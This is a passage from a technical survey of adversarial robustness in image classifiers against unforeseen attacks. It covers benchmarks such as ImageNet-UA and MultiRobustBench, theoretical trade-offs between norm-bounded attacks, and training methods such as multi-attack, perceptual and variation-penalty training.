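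Tuning on the test attacks is the hardest of these problems for outsiders to spot. Developers might, for example, train ten versions of a model and publish the one with the best UA2. ImageNet-UA includes spare attacks to prevent this, so a paper that reports UA2 should state which attacks the developers used for selection. Random variation in the attacks is a smaller problem. Across five random seeds, the UA2 of two ResNet-50 models had standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.04 points.

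MultiRobustBench has a mild form of the problem in the specialists it compares defenses against. Dai and colleagues saved each specialist at the point in training where it did best on the test images. This makes the specialists look slightly stronger than they are, so every defense's ratio is slightly too low.

Both benchmarks exclude some kinds of defense. MultiRobustBench accepts only models that give the same output every time for the same input, have usable gradients and run no optimization when they classify. All 16 of its 2023 entries work through training. Defenses that clean up the input with a random process before classification would need a different test.

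### Scores since 2023

A brief search found no clear successor from 2025 or 2026 to either benchmark, and no new UA2 scores. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) still cites a 2023 leaderboard as the comprehensive one. Newer robustness benchmarks cover other subjects, such as probabilistic robustness (*PRBench*, 2025) and ensembles of minimum-norm attacks (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026).

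In October 2025 the MultiRobustBench site still used the same nine attack types at 20 strengths and offered the same two CIFAR-10 rankings. The records of 67.76 and 3.30 come from the 2023 paper, and later entries may have beaten them. DINOv2's 27.7 on ImageNet-UA is also three years old and is a poor guide to how today's vision models would do. Given DINOv2's results under the stronger searches, anyone who tests a newer model should rerun DINOv2 with the same attacks before claiming progress.

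## Finding out why training on one norm does not carry over

Adversarial training against L∞ noise protects a model from that noise but can leave it with little protection against other attacks. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) reports results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 against L∞ changes of up to 8/255. The model kept 47.5% accuracy under that attack, but only 4.4% when the attacker could also use StAdv, which displaces pixels slightly.

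There are three plausible explanations. The limit used in training may not contain the new attack, which is a geometric mismatch. Resisting one attack may require a model to give up resistance to another, which is a real trade-off. Or the model may have learned to counter only the particular patterns of its training attack, which is a kind of overfitting. The cause matters because a developer can fix a mismatch with a better-shaped limit and overfitting with different training, but no training can remove a real trade-off.

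### What each limit leaves out

An L∞ limit and an L2 limit can each allow changes to a picture that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. An L∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets an attacker change every value by that much. Such a change has an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, well over the L2 limit of 0.5 that developers usually train with. But that L2 limit lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times what the L∞ limit allows.

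The table works out a few examples and adds the usual L1 limit of 2000/255, or about 7.84, on the sum of the changes.

| Change to the picture | Largest change (limit 0.031) | L2 length (limit 0.5) | L1 sum (limit 7.84) | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.496 | 7.84 | All three |
| All 3,072 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | L∞ only |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | L2 and L1 |
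| Seven values by 1 | 1 | 2.65 | 7 | L1 only |
| One-pixel shift of a faint edge | 0.2 | 1.96 | 19.2 | None |

The last row is calculated for a picture with one vertical edge, where the brightness on the two sides differs by only 0.2. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes one column of 32 pixels, or 96 values, by 0.2 each. A warp that bends only 11 pixels of that edge still has an L2 length of 1.15. Both changes exceed the L∞ and L2 limits, though a person would hardly notice either.

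Raising the limits until they contain the shift doesn't work either. An L∞ limit of 0.2 would let the attacker erase the edge by darkening one side by 0.1 and brightening the other by 0.1. An L2 limit of 1.74, the smallest that contains every L∞ change of 8/255, is enough to turn a black pixel white. Any norm limit large enough to contain ordinary shifts also contains changes that destroy what the picture shows, and no model should ignore those.

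### A data model in which the trade-off is unavoidable

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data, no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks. Their data model, which they took from Tsipras and colleagues, has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of feature:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

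The feature x₀ is large and usually indicates the correct class. Each of the other d features is almost pure noise, with a slight bias η toward the correct class, but their sum is very informative.

Suppose p₀ is 0.95, d is 10,000 and α is 2, so η is 0.02. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ is right 95% of the time. Another classifier uses the sign of the sum of the faint features. For the positive class, that sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so this classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

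An L∞ attacker with a limit of 2η, here 0.04, can't flip x₀, which is always +1 or −1. But subtracting 0.04 from every faint feature moves the average of their sum from 200 to −200, which lowers the second classifier's accuracy to 2.3%. An L1 attacker with a total limit of 2 can change that sum by at most 2, but the limit is exactly enough to turn x₀ from +1 to −1, which lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 5%.

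No mixture of the two kinds of feature escapes the problem, and the reason is short. Take an example from the positive class and let the L∞ attacker subtract 2η from each faint feature. The result has an x₀ typical of the positive class and faint features typical of the negative class. Now take an example from the negative class and let the L1 attacker flip x₀. The result has exactly the same distribution. A classifier that receives such an input must answer + or −, and whatever it answers is wrong for one of the two cases. The same holds with the classes swapped. So for every classifier f,

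$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{err}(f; L_\infty) + \mathrm{err}(f; L_1)\big] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which is no better than always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ noise and small rotations or shifts. They arrange the features in a grid and let the attacker move x₀ to any of N positions, where it is hard to find among the faint features. A model can resist this attack by ignoring those positions, but then it can't use x₀ and is vulnerable to L∞ noise. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

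The proof assumes the data has no third kind of feature that survives both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. They offer a weaker hypothesis, that current models learn superficial image statistics that may behave like the features in the proof.

They also measured the trade-off in real networks by training them on whichever attack did the most damage to each picture. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training against several attack types usually raised error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against one type alone. The exception was MNIST with L1, L2 and L∞ noise together, where accuracy was only 52%. Part of the cause was gradient masking, in which the model's gradients become useless to the attacker without the model becoming robust.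 The model seemed to resist L1 and L2 noise during training but failed against attacks that did not rely on gradients.

The true drop in accuracy may be somewhat larger than 5 to 10 points. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares its models with theirs and notes that they do not mention restarting their attacks from random points, so a more thorough search for attacks might have lowered some of the accuracies.

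An attacker can also blend attacks, for example by adding half-strength noise to a half-strength rotation. For linear classifiers, Tramèr and Boneh prove that blending two norm-bounded attacks is no stronger than choosing the better one for each picture. But a blend of L∞ noise and rotation can be stronger than either alone. Their networks behaved the same way, so even if a model is trained on both noise and rotations, a blend of the two can be an attack it has not seen.

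### A bound on the gap between trained and unseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal approach the problem from the other side and ask when robustness must carry over. They split a classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a final classifier that acts on those numbers. The *variation* of h over a set of allowed changes N is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of a picture, averaged over pictures:

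$$\mathcal{V}(h,N) = \mathbb{E}\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

Let S be the set of changes used in training and T a larger set that also contains the unseen attack. Their theorem bounds the difference in average worst-case loss between the two:

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T)$$

Here σ limits how fast the final classifier's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The original picture belongs to both S and T. The features of the worst picture in T are within a limited distance of the original's, so the loss on it can be only a limited amount higher than the loss on the original.

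The bound is informative when ρσV(h,T) is small compared with how far the loss could still rise. Suppose the loss can't exceed 1, the loss under the trained attack is 0.5, and ρσ is 1. A variation of 0.2 then guarantees a loss of at most 0.7 under the unseen attack. A variation of 3 gives a bound of 3.5, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. High variation also doesn't imply a large increase in loss, because features may vary a lot in ways that the final classifier ignores.

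Nobody can compute V(h,T) without knowing the unseen attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal therefore look for an *expansion function*, which uses the variation over the trained attack to bound the variation over the larger set, whatever the feature extractor. This bound must fall to zero as the variation over the trained attack does. When S contains only clean pictures, no such function exists in general, because the variation over a single picture is zero however fragile the features are.

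An expansion function does exist for linear features and norm-bounded attacks. A single feature w·x can vary by 2ε‖w‖₁ within an L∞ limit of ε, and by 2r‖w‖₂ within an L2 limit of r. The L2 norm of the weights never exceeds their L1 norm, so with the usual CIFAR-10 limits, an L2 attack can move the feature at most r/ε ≈ 16 times as far as an L∞ attack. It reaches this maximum when the feature depends on only one input value. A perturbation within the L∞ limit can have an L2 norm of up to 1.74, so an L∞ attack can move the feature at most 1.74/0.5 ≈ 3.5 times as far as an L2 attack, which happens when all the weights have the same size.

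So a model that has learned to keep its L2 variation small gets a tighter guarantee against L∞ attacks than a model that has learned to keep its L∞ variation small gets against L2 attacks. The example also suggests that L∞ training could do harm by rewarding a small ‖w‖₁. This favors features that depend on a few values, and L2 attacks can move those features most easily.

It is less clear whether any of this holds for deep networks. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal measured both variations in 315 saved versions of 15 ResNet-18 models and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope could bound one by the other. But all the pairs they plotted were norm-bounded, so the plots provide no evidence about warps. They concede that the bounds "can be quite loose" and may predict the unseen loss poorly. The theory's most useful product has been a training penalty on variation.

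### What happens as training gets stronger

The 2019 version of ImageNet-UA contains the clearest measurements. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes with a range of limits on attack strength, measured on a 0-to-255 scale. At each training step they drew the strength at random between zero and the limit, so models with high limits also trained on small changes. The scores below show accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy that specialist models reached, and the unseen score is an average over six held-out attacks.

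| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Unseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, limit 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
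| L2, limit 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Training on one norm helps a good deal at first. With an L∞ limit of 4, the score on unseen attacks triples from 14.0 to 42.3, while clean accuracy falls by 2.8 points. The best L2-trained model scores 50.7. L2 training helped substantially against every held-out attack except Fog, even against Elastic, Snow and Gabor, which look nothing like L2 noise.

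Raising the L∞ training limit further, from 4 to 32, increases the L∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowers the unseen score from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would choose the model trained at 16 or 32, and both do worse against unseen attacks than the model trained at 4. Kang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to L∞ distortions.

The choice of norm hardly matters when training is mild. The most mildly trained L∞ model in the table has a clean accuracy of 83.9% and an unseen score of 42.3, and interpolating between the L2 rows gives about the same score at that clean accuracy. With stronger training that lowers clean accuracy to 74.5%, L2 training leads by about 13 points on the unseen score.

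Geometry accounts for some of that lead. Each image has 150,528 values, so an L2 limit of 2,400 allows a change of about 6 to every value, which covers everything an L∞ attacker with a limit of 6 can do. An L2 attacker can also turn 29 black pixels white, which no L∞ limit in the table permits. Training on L2 noise therefore exposes a model to both faint changes everywhere and large changes in a few places.

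### How solid is the lead of L2?

In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the comparison on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with the eight test attacks behind UA2. A standard ResNet-50 had a UA2 of 1.6%. Training with an L∞ limit of 8/255 raised it to 10.0%, and training with an L2 limit of 5 (on a 0-to-1 scale) raised it to 13.9%. Both lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% by at least 20 points. The protection varied widely between attacks. L∞ training raised accuracy against Snow from 0.1% to 15.6%, but neither kind of training raised it above 3% against Gabor or 1% against Kaleidoscope.

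Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but its lead over L∞ training comes from a single attack, JPEG, against which the L2 model has 39.7% accuracy and the L∞ model 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, the L∞ model is slightly ahead, with 10.4% accuracy to the L2 model's 10.2%. A plausible reason is that the transform used in JPEG compression roughly preserves the L2 length of a change but not its largest entry. Small changes to the 64 coefficients of an 8 × 8 block can add up to a much larger change in one pixel.

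In the 2023 results, UA2 rose from 6.4 to 7.9 to 10.0% as the L∞ limit used in training went from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. The 2019 study found that the score on unseen attacks started to fall only above 8/255, where the 2023 series stops, so the two studies don't conflict.

More training data may remove the difference between the norms. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 45.8% after L2 training and 41.5% after L∞ training. With a training set a thousand times larger, generated by a diffusion model, the figures were 51.2% and 51.5%. They also halved the perturbation limits used in training for both norms, so the extra data may not account for all of the change.

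A comparison between two norms also depends on the limit chosen for each. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal used the same L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with much larger pictures. Because those pictures have many more pixel values, a total change of 0.5 is very faint. When tested against StAdv as well as the training attack, the L2 model on ImageNette kept 1.3% accuracy, while a model trained with an L∞ limit of 8/255 kept 34.3%. On MultiRobustBench, the same training method ranks second by average with L2 noise and seventh with L∞ noise, but the L∞ version has the best score against Elastic.

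### Larger networks and longer training

Larger networks usually do better against the attack they trained on. The three CIFAR-10 networks that Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal trained with an L∞ limit of 8/255 follow this pattern, but the order reverses when the attacker can also use stronger L∞ noise, L2 noise, StAdv and recoloring.

| Network | Training attack | Training attack or StAdv | Training attack or any of the four |
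|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an older design | 44.4% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10, the largest ResNet of the three | 49.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

For all three, every picture that was classified correctly under the L∞ attack was also classified correctly after its colors were shifted. Protection can therefore carry over completely to some attack types while failing on others.

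Dai and colleagues studied network size more systematically for MultiRobustBench. They trained ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, three times each, and found that the two smaller networks generally had higher clean accuracy and better scores across the nine attack types. They suggest that large networks overfit to the attack types used in training. Their main results come from training with LPIPS, the perceptual distance. For L∞ and L2 training, they report only that larger networks are not always better.

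Size itself doesn't seem to be harmful. Among ConvNeXt-V2 models without adversarial training, Kaufmann and colleagues found that UA2 rose from 9.8% at 29 million parameters to 19.1% at 198 million. L∞ training can also work well in modern networks. A ConvNeXt-base trained with a limit of 4/255 had a UA2 of 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for a ResNet-50 with the same limit. The two models differ in design as well as size, and because UA2 is an average, the higher score does not contradict a loss in the worst case.

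When Dai and colleagues trained for more epochs (passes through the data), the average score generally rose while the overall worst-case score fell. The worst-case score fell because the models became weaker against Elastic, a kind of warp. For every other attack type, the worst-case score rose.

A million additional synthetic pictures raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training pictures, and the standard remedy is more pictures. If these models overfit, they probably fit the attack type too closely, and more pictures under the same attack don't change that.

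### What norm-trained models learn

An ℓ1 attacker can use a fixed budget to make large changes to a few values or small changes to many. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested how much attacks on norm-trained models depend on large changes by keeping the budget fixed and capping the change to any single value.

Against standard models, the L1 attack hardly depended on large changes to single values. It fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 89.0% of ImageNet pictures without a cap, and on 85.0% when no value could change by more than 4/255. With the same budget and no cap, it fooled an L∞-trained vision transformer on 20.8% of pictures. No cap tested, up to 64/255, preserved at least 95% of that success rate. The same was true of an L∞-trained transformer on CIFAR-10. The geometric account predicts this difference. The trained models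 resist faint changes spread across the picture, so the attacker has to make large changes in a few places, which an L∞ limit rules out.

The results for a second L1 attack were less clear. On ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 did not reduce its success against the L∞-trained transformer, but the attack fooled that model on only 6.0% of images even without the cap. The standard and L∞-trained models also had different architectures, so training may not explain all of the difference in their results.

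If norm training taught a model to see as people do, we would expect the model to withstand most changes that do not fool people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers trained with an L∞ limit of 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two classifiers to favor different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

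Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6 to 51.3% of the pictures made so that it and another classifier would disagree, while the majority vote of other people predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. Exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with the person on every picture, so the average over all four has to be 50%, and the figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. The experiment could have found that one classifier was consistently closer to people than the others, but it didn't.

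The better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched people's 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time and guessing would give 50%. Norm training seems to produce categories that partly match human ones. This is consistent with partial protection against unseen attacks, but Reznik and colleagues did not test attacks, so the link is an inference.

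### Which explanation fits the evidence

Geometric mismatch explains the weakness to warps and to large changes in single values, and part of the lead of L2 training in 2019. It can't explain why stronger L∞ training made the score on unseen attacks worse. Every change within a limit of 4 is also within a limit of 32, so if only the range of changes covered in training mattered, the larger limit would never hurt.

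Lost clean accuracy may explain some of that decline. If the unseen score had shrunk in proportion to clean accuracy between limits of 4 and 32, it would have fallen to about 35.7, and that fall would account for more than half of the actual drop. But the strongest L2 model has even lower clean accuracy, at 68.3%, and still has an unseen score of 50.5. Something specific to heavy L∞ training must therefore cause the rest, and overfitting to the attack is the most natural explanation. The evidence for overfitting is still thin because it comes mainly from one network design on 100 classes.

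A trade-off that no classifier could avoid, like the one in the proof, is very unlikely for ordinary pictures. People correctly labeled about 91% of the attacked pictures in ImageNet-UA, so these must contain features that survive all eight attacks. The networks people train today may still face a trade-off, but it looks small compared with the loss to be explained. Tramèr and Boneh's networks usually lost 5 to 10 points when they were trained against several attack types. The ResNet-18 that was never trained on StAdv lost 43 points when the attacker could use StAdv. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different spatial attacks, but most of the loss seems to come from not training on the attack.

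The 2019 sweep suggests that there may be a trade-off between L∞ and unseen-attack scores among the models with the highest L∞ scores. Switching the training attack from L∞ with a limit of 8 to L2 with a limit of 2,400 lowered the L∞ score by 3 points and raised the score against unseen attacks by 8.5. Kang and colleagues also trained on L∞ and L2 noise together, which took twice the compute, and got an L∞ score of 81.5 and an unseen score of 50.9. None of these models combined an L∞ score above 82 with an unseen score above 43. It is unknown whether a larger network or better training could.

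Poor results from joint training are not always evidence of a trade-off. When Kang and colleagues trained a model on L1 noise alone with a limit of 306,000, it scored 87 against L1 and 59 against L∞. When they added L∞ noise to the training, the scores fell to 62 and 44. In a trade-off, the loss of L1 robustness would have come with a gain in L∞ robustness, but the model became less robust to both. It is more likely that the training procedure failed to find a good solution, which better training could fix.

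## Choosing a training method meant to cover unseen attacks

A developer who wants an image classifier to withstand unseen attacks can train it on more kinds of attack, penalize features that attacks change easily, use more or better training data, or clean up each picture before classifying it. Every method relies on a guess about what unseen attacks have in common with something the developer already has. Several published gains are smaller when measured against the best norm-trained model instead of a weaker one.

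Most of the scores below come from Kaufmann and colleagues and are UA2 values, the mean accuracy over their eight test attacks. On CIFAR-10 they use the same eight attack types, with settings adjusted for small images. The baseline there is plain L2 training with a limit of 1, which reaches a UA2 of 45.8% and a clean accuracy of 82.3%.

### Training on several attacks at once

Suppose the developer has n attack types, and S₁ to Sₙ are the sets of changes they allow. Adversarial training can then use the worst attack for each picture, or the average over all of them:

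$$\text{maximum:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

$$\text{average:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

If a model's losses on a picture are 0.2 with noise, 0.5 with recoloring and 1.4 with warping, the maximum rule trains the model on the warped version alone, while the average rule trains it to lower the mean of the three losses, 0.7. The maximum rule fits an attacker who picks the most effective attack for each picture. Under the average rule, a model can still fail badly on one attack type if it does well on the others. Both rules require running every attack on every picture, so training on three attack types takes roughly three times as much computation as training on one.

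Either rule helps against an unseen attack only if that attack resembles something in the training sets. Training on more norms doesn't guarantee that resemblance. When Kang and colleagues added L∞ noise to L2 training, the score on unseen attacks barely changed.

Madaan, Shin and Hwang used a second network, the Meta Noise Generator, to learn which noise to add during training so that the classifier resists several norm-bounded attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 51.1% for this method on CIFAR-10. In their main text, they compare that with 21.4%, which they describe as the best norm-trained baseline. That would make the gain almost 30 points.

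The 21.4% baseline is wrong. It belongs to a model trained on L2 noise with a limit of 2, whose clean accuracy is 95.5%, almost the same as the 95.8% of an undefended network. Training with half that limit lowered clean accuracy to 82.3%, so either the training with a limit of 2 failed or someone mislabeled the row. The paper's detailed table lists 39.8% for L∞ training, and another table lists the 45.8% for L2 training quoted above. Learned noise gains 5.3 points over the best baseline.

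Extra training data may explain even those 5.3 points. The model with a UA2 of 51.1% has a clean accuracy of 88.9%. On MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues list two learned-noise models, one trained with extra data that has a clean accuracy of 88.87% and one trained without it that has 81.45%. The model Kaufmann and colleagues tested is therefore probably the one with extra data, while the baseline that scored 45.8% was trained without it. L∞ training on a very large generated dataset reaches 51.5% with a clean accuracy of 92.4%, without learned noise.

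### Newer methods that sort or sample attacks

Xie, He and Fang (2026) argue in *TaFD* that training on noise and color changes together creates a conflict. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and u a direction along which the loss must change by at least C for the model to work. The shortest gradient that satisfies this has length C/‖u‖. If the model must also be unaffected by color changes, g has to be perpendicular to the set V of color directions, so its length must be at least C/dist(u, V), where dist(u, V) is the distance from u to V.

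If u is (3, 4), C is 10, and the first axis is the only color direction, then the shortest gradient has length 10/5 = 2. Ruling out color raises the length to 10/4 = 2.5, which makes the model 25% more sensitive to faint L2 noise. The argument covers only very small changes, and it requires the useful direction to overlap partly with color. It doesn't show how large the conflict is in a trained network.

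TaFD (Threat-aware Frequency Decoupling) tries to avoid the conflict by giving different attacks different parts of the network. Norm-bounded attacks mostly change fine texture, while color attacks shift broad areas, so the two look different in a picture's frequency spectrum. The method has three steps:

1. It measures how each training attack spreads its energy over the spectrum and sorts the attack types into groups, six by default.
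2. A small classifier learns to predict the group from the picture.
3. At several layers, the network filters the frequencies according to the predicted group and sends the result to a convolution reserved for that group.

Xie and colleagues trained and tested on two norm-bounded attacks and five color attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, TaFD averaged 60.2% accuracy over the seven attacks, compared with 54.7% for the average rule. Its lowest accuracy was 34.4%, against L∞ noise. The advertised improvement of about 11 points is the largest they found across six combinations of dataset and network. In one of the six, TaFD scored lower than learned noise, 12.2% compared with 14.1%.

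All of these attacks were also used in training. At test time the norm-bounded attacks ran for 100 steps instead of 10, and the others kept their training settings. A second experiment, on "broader" threats, added StAdv, which displaces pixels, and GPGD, which is designed to stay within the range of natural-looking pictures. Like the first, it compared methods for training on a known set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, TaFD averaged 53.6% over the five attacks in that set.

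The margins over other methods are also hard to interpret. Learned noise scored 1.7% against L∞ noise on the ResNet-34 but 40.1% on another network, MobileViT-XS, although its training included L∞ noise both times. A model trained on an attack should score well above 1.7% against it, so some of the baselines probably trained badly.

Because an attacker could also target the group classifier, Xie and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that aims for both a wrong label and a wrong group. With L∞ noise, the group classifier almost never chose the right group, but final accuracy did not fall for any of the seven attacks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the two aims competed and the combined attack became worse at causing wrong labels. A harder test would keep the picture assigned to each of the six groups in turn, try to cause a wrong label under that assignment, and count the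 picture as broken if any attempt worked.

TaFD takes fairly little compute to train. Raising the number of groups from one to seven increased training time from 49.0 to 81.7 minutes and memory use by less than 1.5%. But the classifier must assign every picture to a group, including pictures altered by an attack that fits none of the groups, and the experiments don't show what happens in that case.

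Running every attack on every picture takes a lot of computing time, which a developer can reduce by drawing one attack type for each training step. *Generalizing Robustness from $\ell_p$ to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, fine-tunes a norm-trained model this way. The method first tests how robust the model is on individual pictures, then runs a warm-up, and then keeps adjusting how often it draws each attack type.

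The same method also appeared as *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025). A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with uncertain payoffs, here the attack types to train on. One standard rule picks the option with the highest value of

$$\bar r_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where r̄ᵢ is the average payoff of option i so far, nᵢ is how often the developer has tried it, and t is the total number of tries. If 80 steps on color attacks had an average payoff of 0.30 and 20 steps on warps had 0.25, the rule gives 0.54 for color and 0.73 for warps. It picks warps because the developer has tried them less.

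"Unforeseen" in the first title seems to mean new to the original norm-trained model. The method fine-tunes on these attacks and calibrates its sampling across them, so by the definition used here they are no longer unseen after fine-tuning. The second title, which calls the method multi-attack training, fits better. The method may balance known attacks well, but that is different from withstanding an attack left out of training.

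### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tried to replace the pixel norm with a measure closer to human vision. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, uses the LPIPS distance:

$$d(x,x') = \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2, \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

Here φ(x) is the list of activations that a fixed network, such as the early image classifier AlexNet, produces for the picture at several layers, rescaled so that no layer dominates because of its size. If two rescaled activations change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) and the rest stay the same, the distance is √0.08, or about 0.28. That is within a limit of 0.5, no matter how much the pixel values have changed.

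The method assumes that an unseen attack which leaves a picture recognizable will also keep it close to the original in LPIPS distance. A small warp can meet this condition even when it is far outside an L2 limit. Training therefore covers a much broader range of changes, but this makes it harder to say which attacks are "unseen". Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal point out that the LPIPS attack contains a large portion of the norm, color and displacement attacks on which Laidlaw and colleagues tested. Success against those attacks shows that the wider limit covers them, but it is weaker evidence of robustness to attacks outside that limit.

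The training attack is also harder to compute. Clipping each pixel is enough to bring a change back inside an L∞ limit, but there is no such shortcut when a network measures the distance. The usual attack therefore subtracts a penalty from its objective when the picture exceeds the limit. Every step also requires a pass through that network.

Kaufmann and colleagues report in the main text of the ImageNet-UA paper that perceptual training reached a UA2 of 26.2% on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-trained model. But their detailed table lists an L2-trained model at 25.0%, which reduces the gain from 3.6 points to 1.2. Perceptual training still comes out ahead, with higher clean accuracy as well (75.0% compared with 71.6%).

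### Penalizing variation

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal took a different approach. Their bound on losses under unseen attacks depends on how much a model's features vary over the allowed changes, so they add this variation to the training objective:

$$\min_{g,h}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)} L\big(g(h(x')),y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

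The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss, with feature extractor h and final classifier g. The second is λ times the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of a picture. In most of the experiments, the features are the network's raw scores for each class. If the two versions furthest apart have scores of (3, 1) and (1, 2), the distance is √5 ≈ 2.24, and a λ of 0.5 adds 1.12 to the loss. Searching for this pair adds computation to every training step.

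The penalty is computed using only the training attack, on the assumption that features which change little under that attack will also change fairly little under others. The table shows accuracy before and after adding the penalty. In the last column, for each picture, the attacker can choose the training attack, stronger L∞ noise, stronger L2 noise, StAdv or recoloring.

| Dataset and network | Training attack | λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against any of the attacks |
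|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L2 | 1 | 88.5 → 85.2% | 0.3 → 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L∞ | 0.5 | 82.8 → 72.9% | 2.5 → 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | L∞ | 0.7 | 85.9 → 72.7% | 1.1 → 14.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | L∞ | 0.1 | 79.7 → 77.8% | 4.4 → 6.8% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | L∞ | 0.1 | 80.6 → 78.0% | 25.7 → 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | L∞ | 0.2 | 54.9 → 49.0% | 2.4 → 3.5% |

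The penalty helped in every row, and accuracy on the training attack stayed about the same or rose slightly. The largest gain against a single new attack was 33.6 points, when the L2-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 went from 0.8% to 34.4% against StAdv. The WideResNet went from the lowest worst-case accuracy of the three L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks to the highest, so its size did not make its earlier weakness unavoidable. But it lost 13.2 points of clean accuracy to gain 13.6 under attack, a trade-off few developers would accept for a product that mostly handles ordinary pictures.

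The developer also has to choose the strength λ. A higher λ generally raises worst-case accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, and the rows above use values between 0.1 and 1. If the developer tries several values and keeps the one that does best against StAdv, the defense has been tuned on StAdv, which no longer counts as an unseen attack.

Combining the penalty with perceptual training works better. The next table gives accuracies in percent for ResNet-50 models on CIFAR-10. The last column gives accuracy under the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), the strongest attack within an LPIPS limit. The limit is always 0.5.

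| Training limit | λ | Clean | StAdv | Recoloring | L2 | L∞ | Any of these four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 37.1 | 31.4 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 33.3 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 35.1 | 29.4 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

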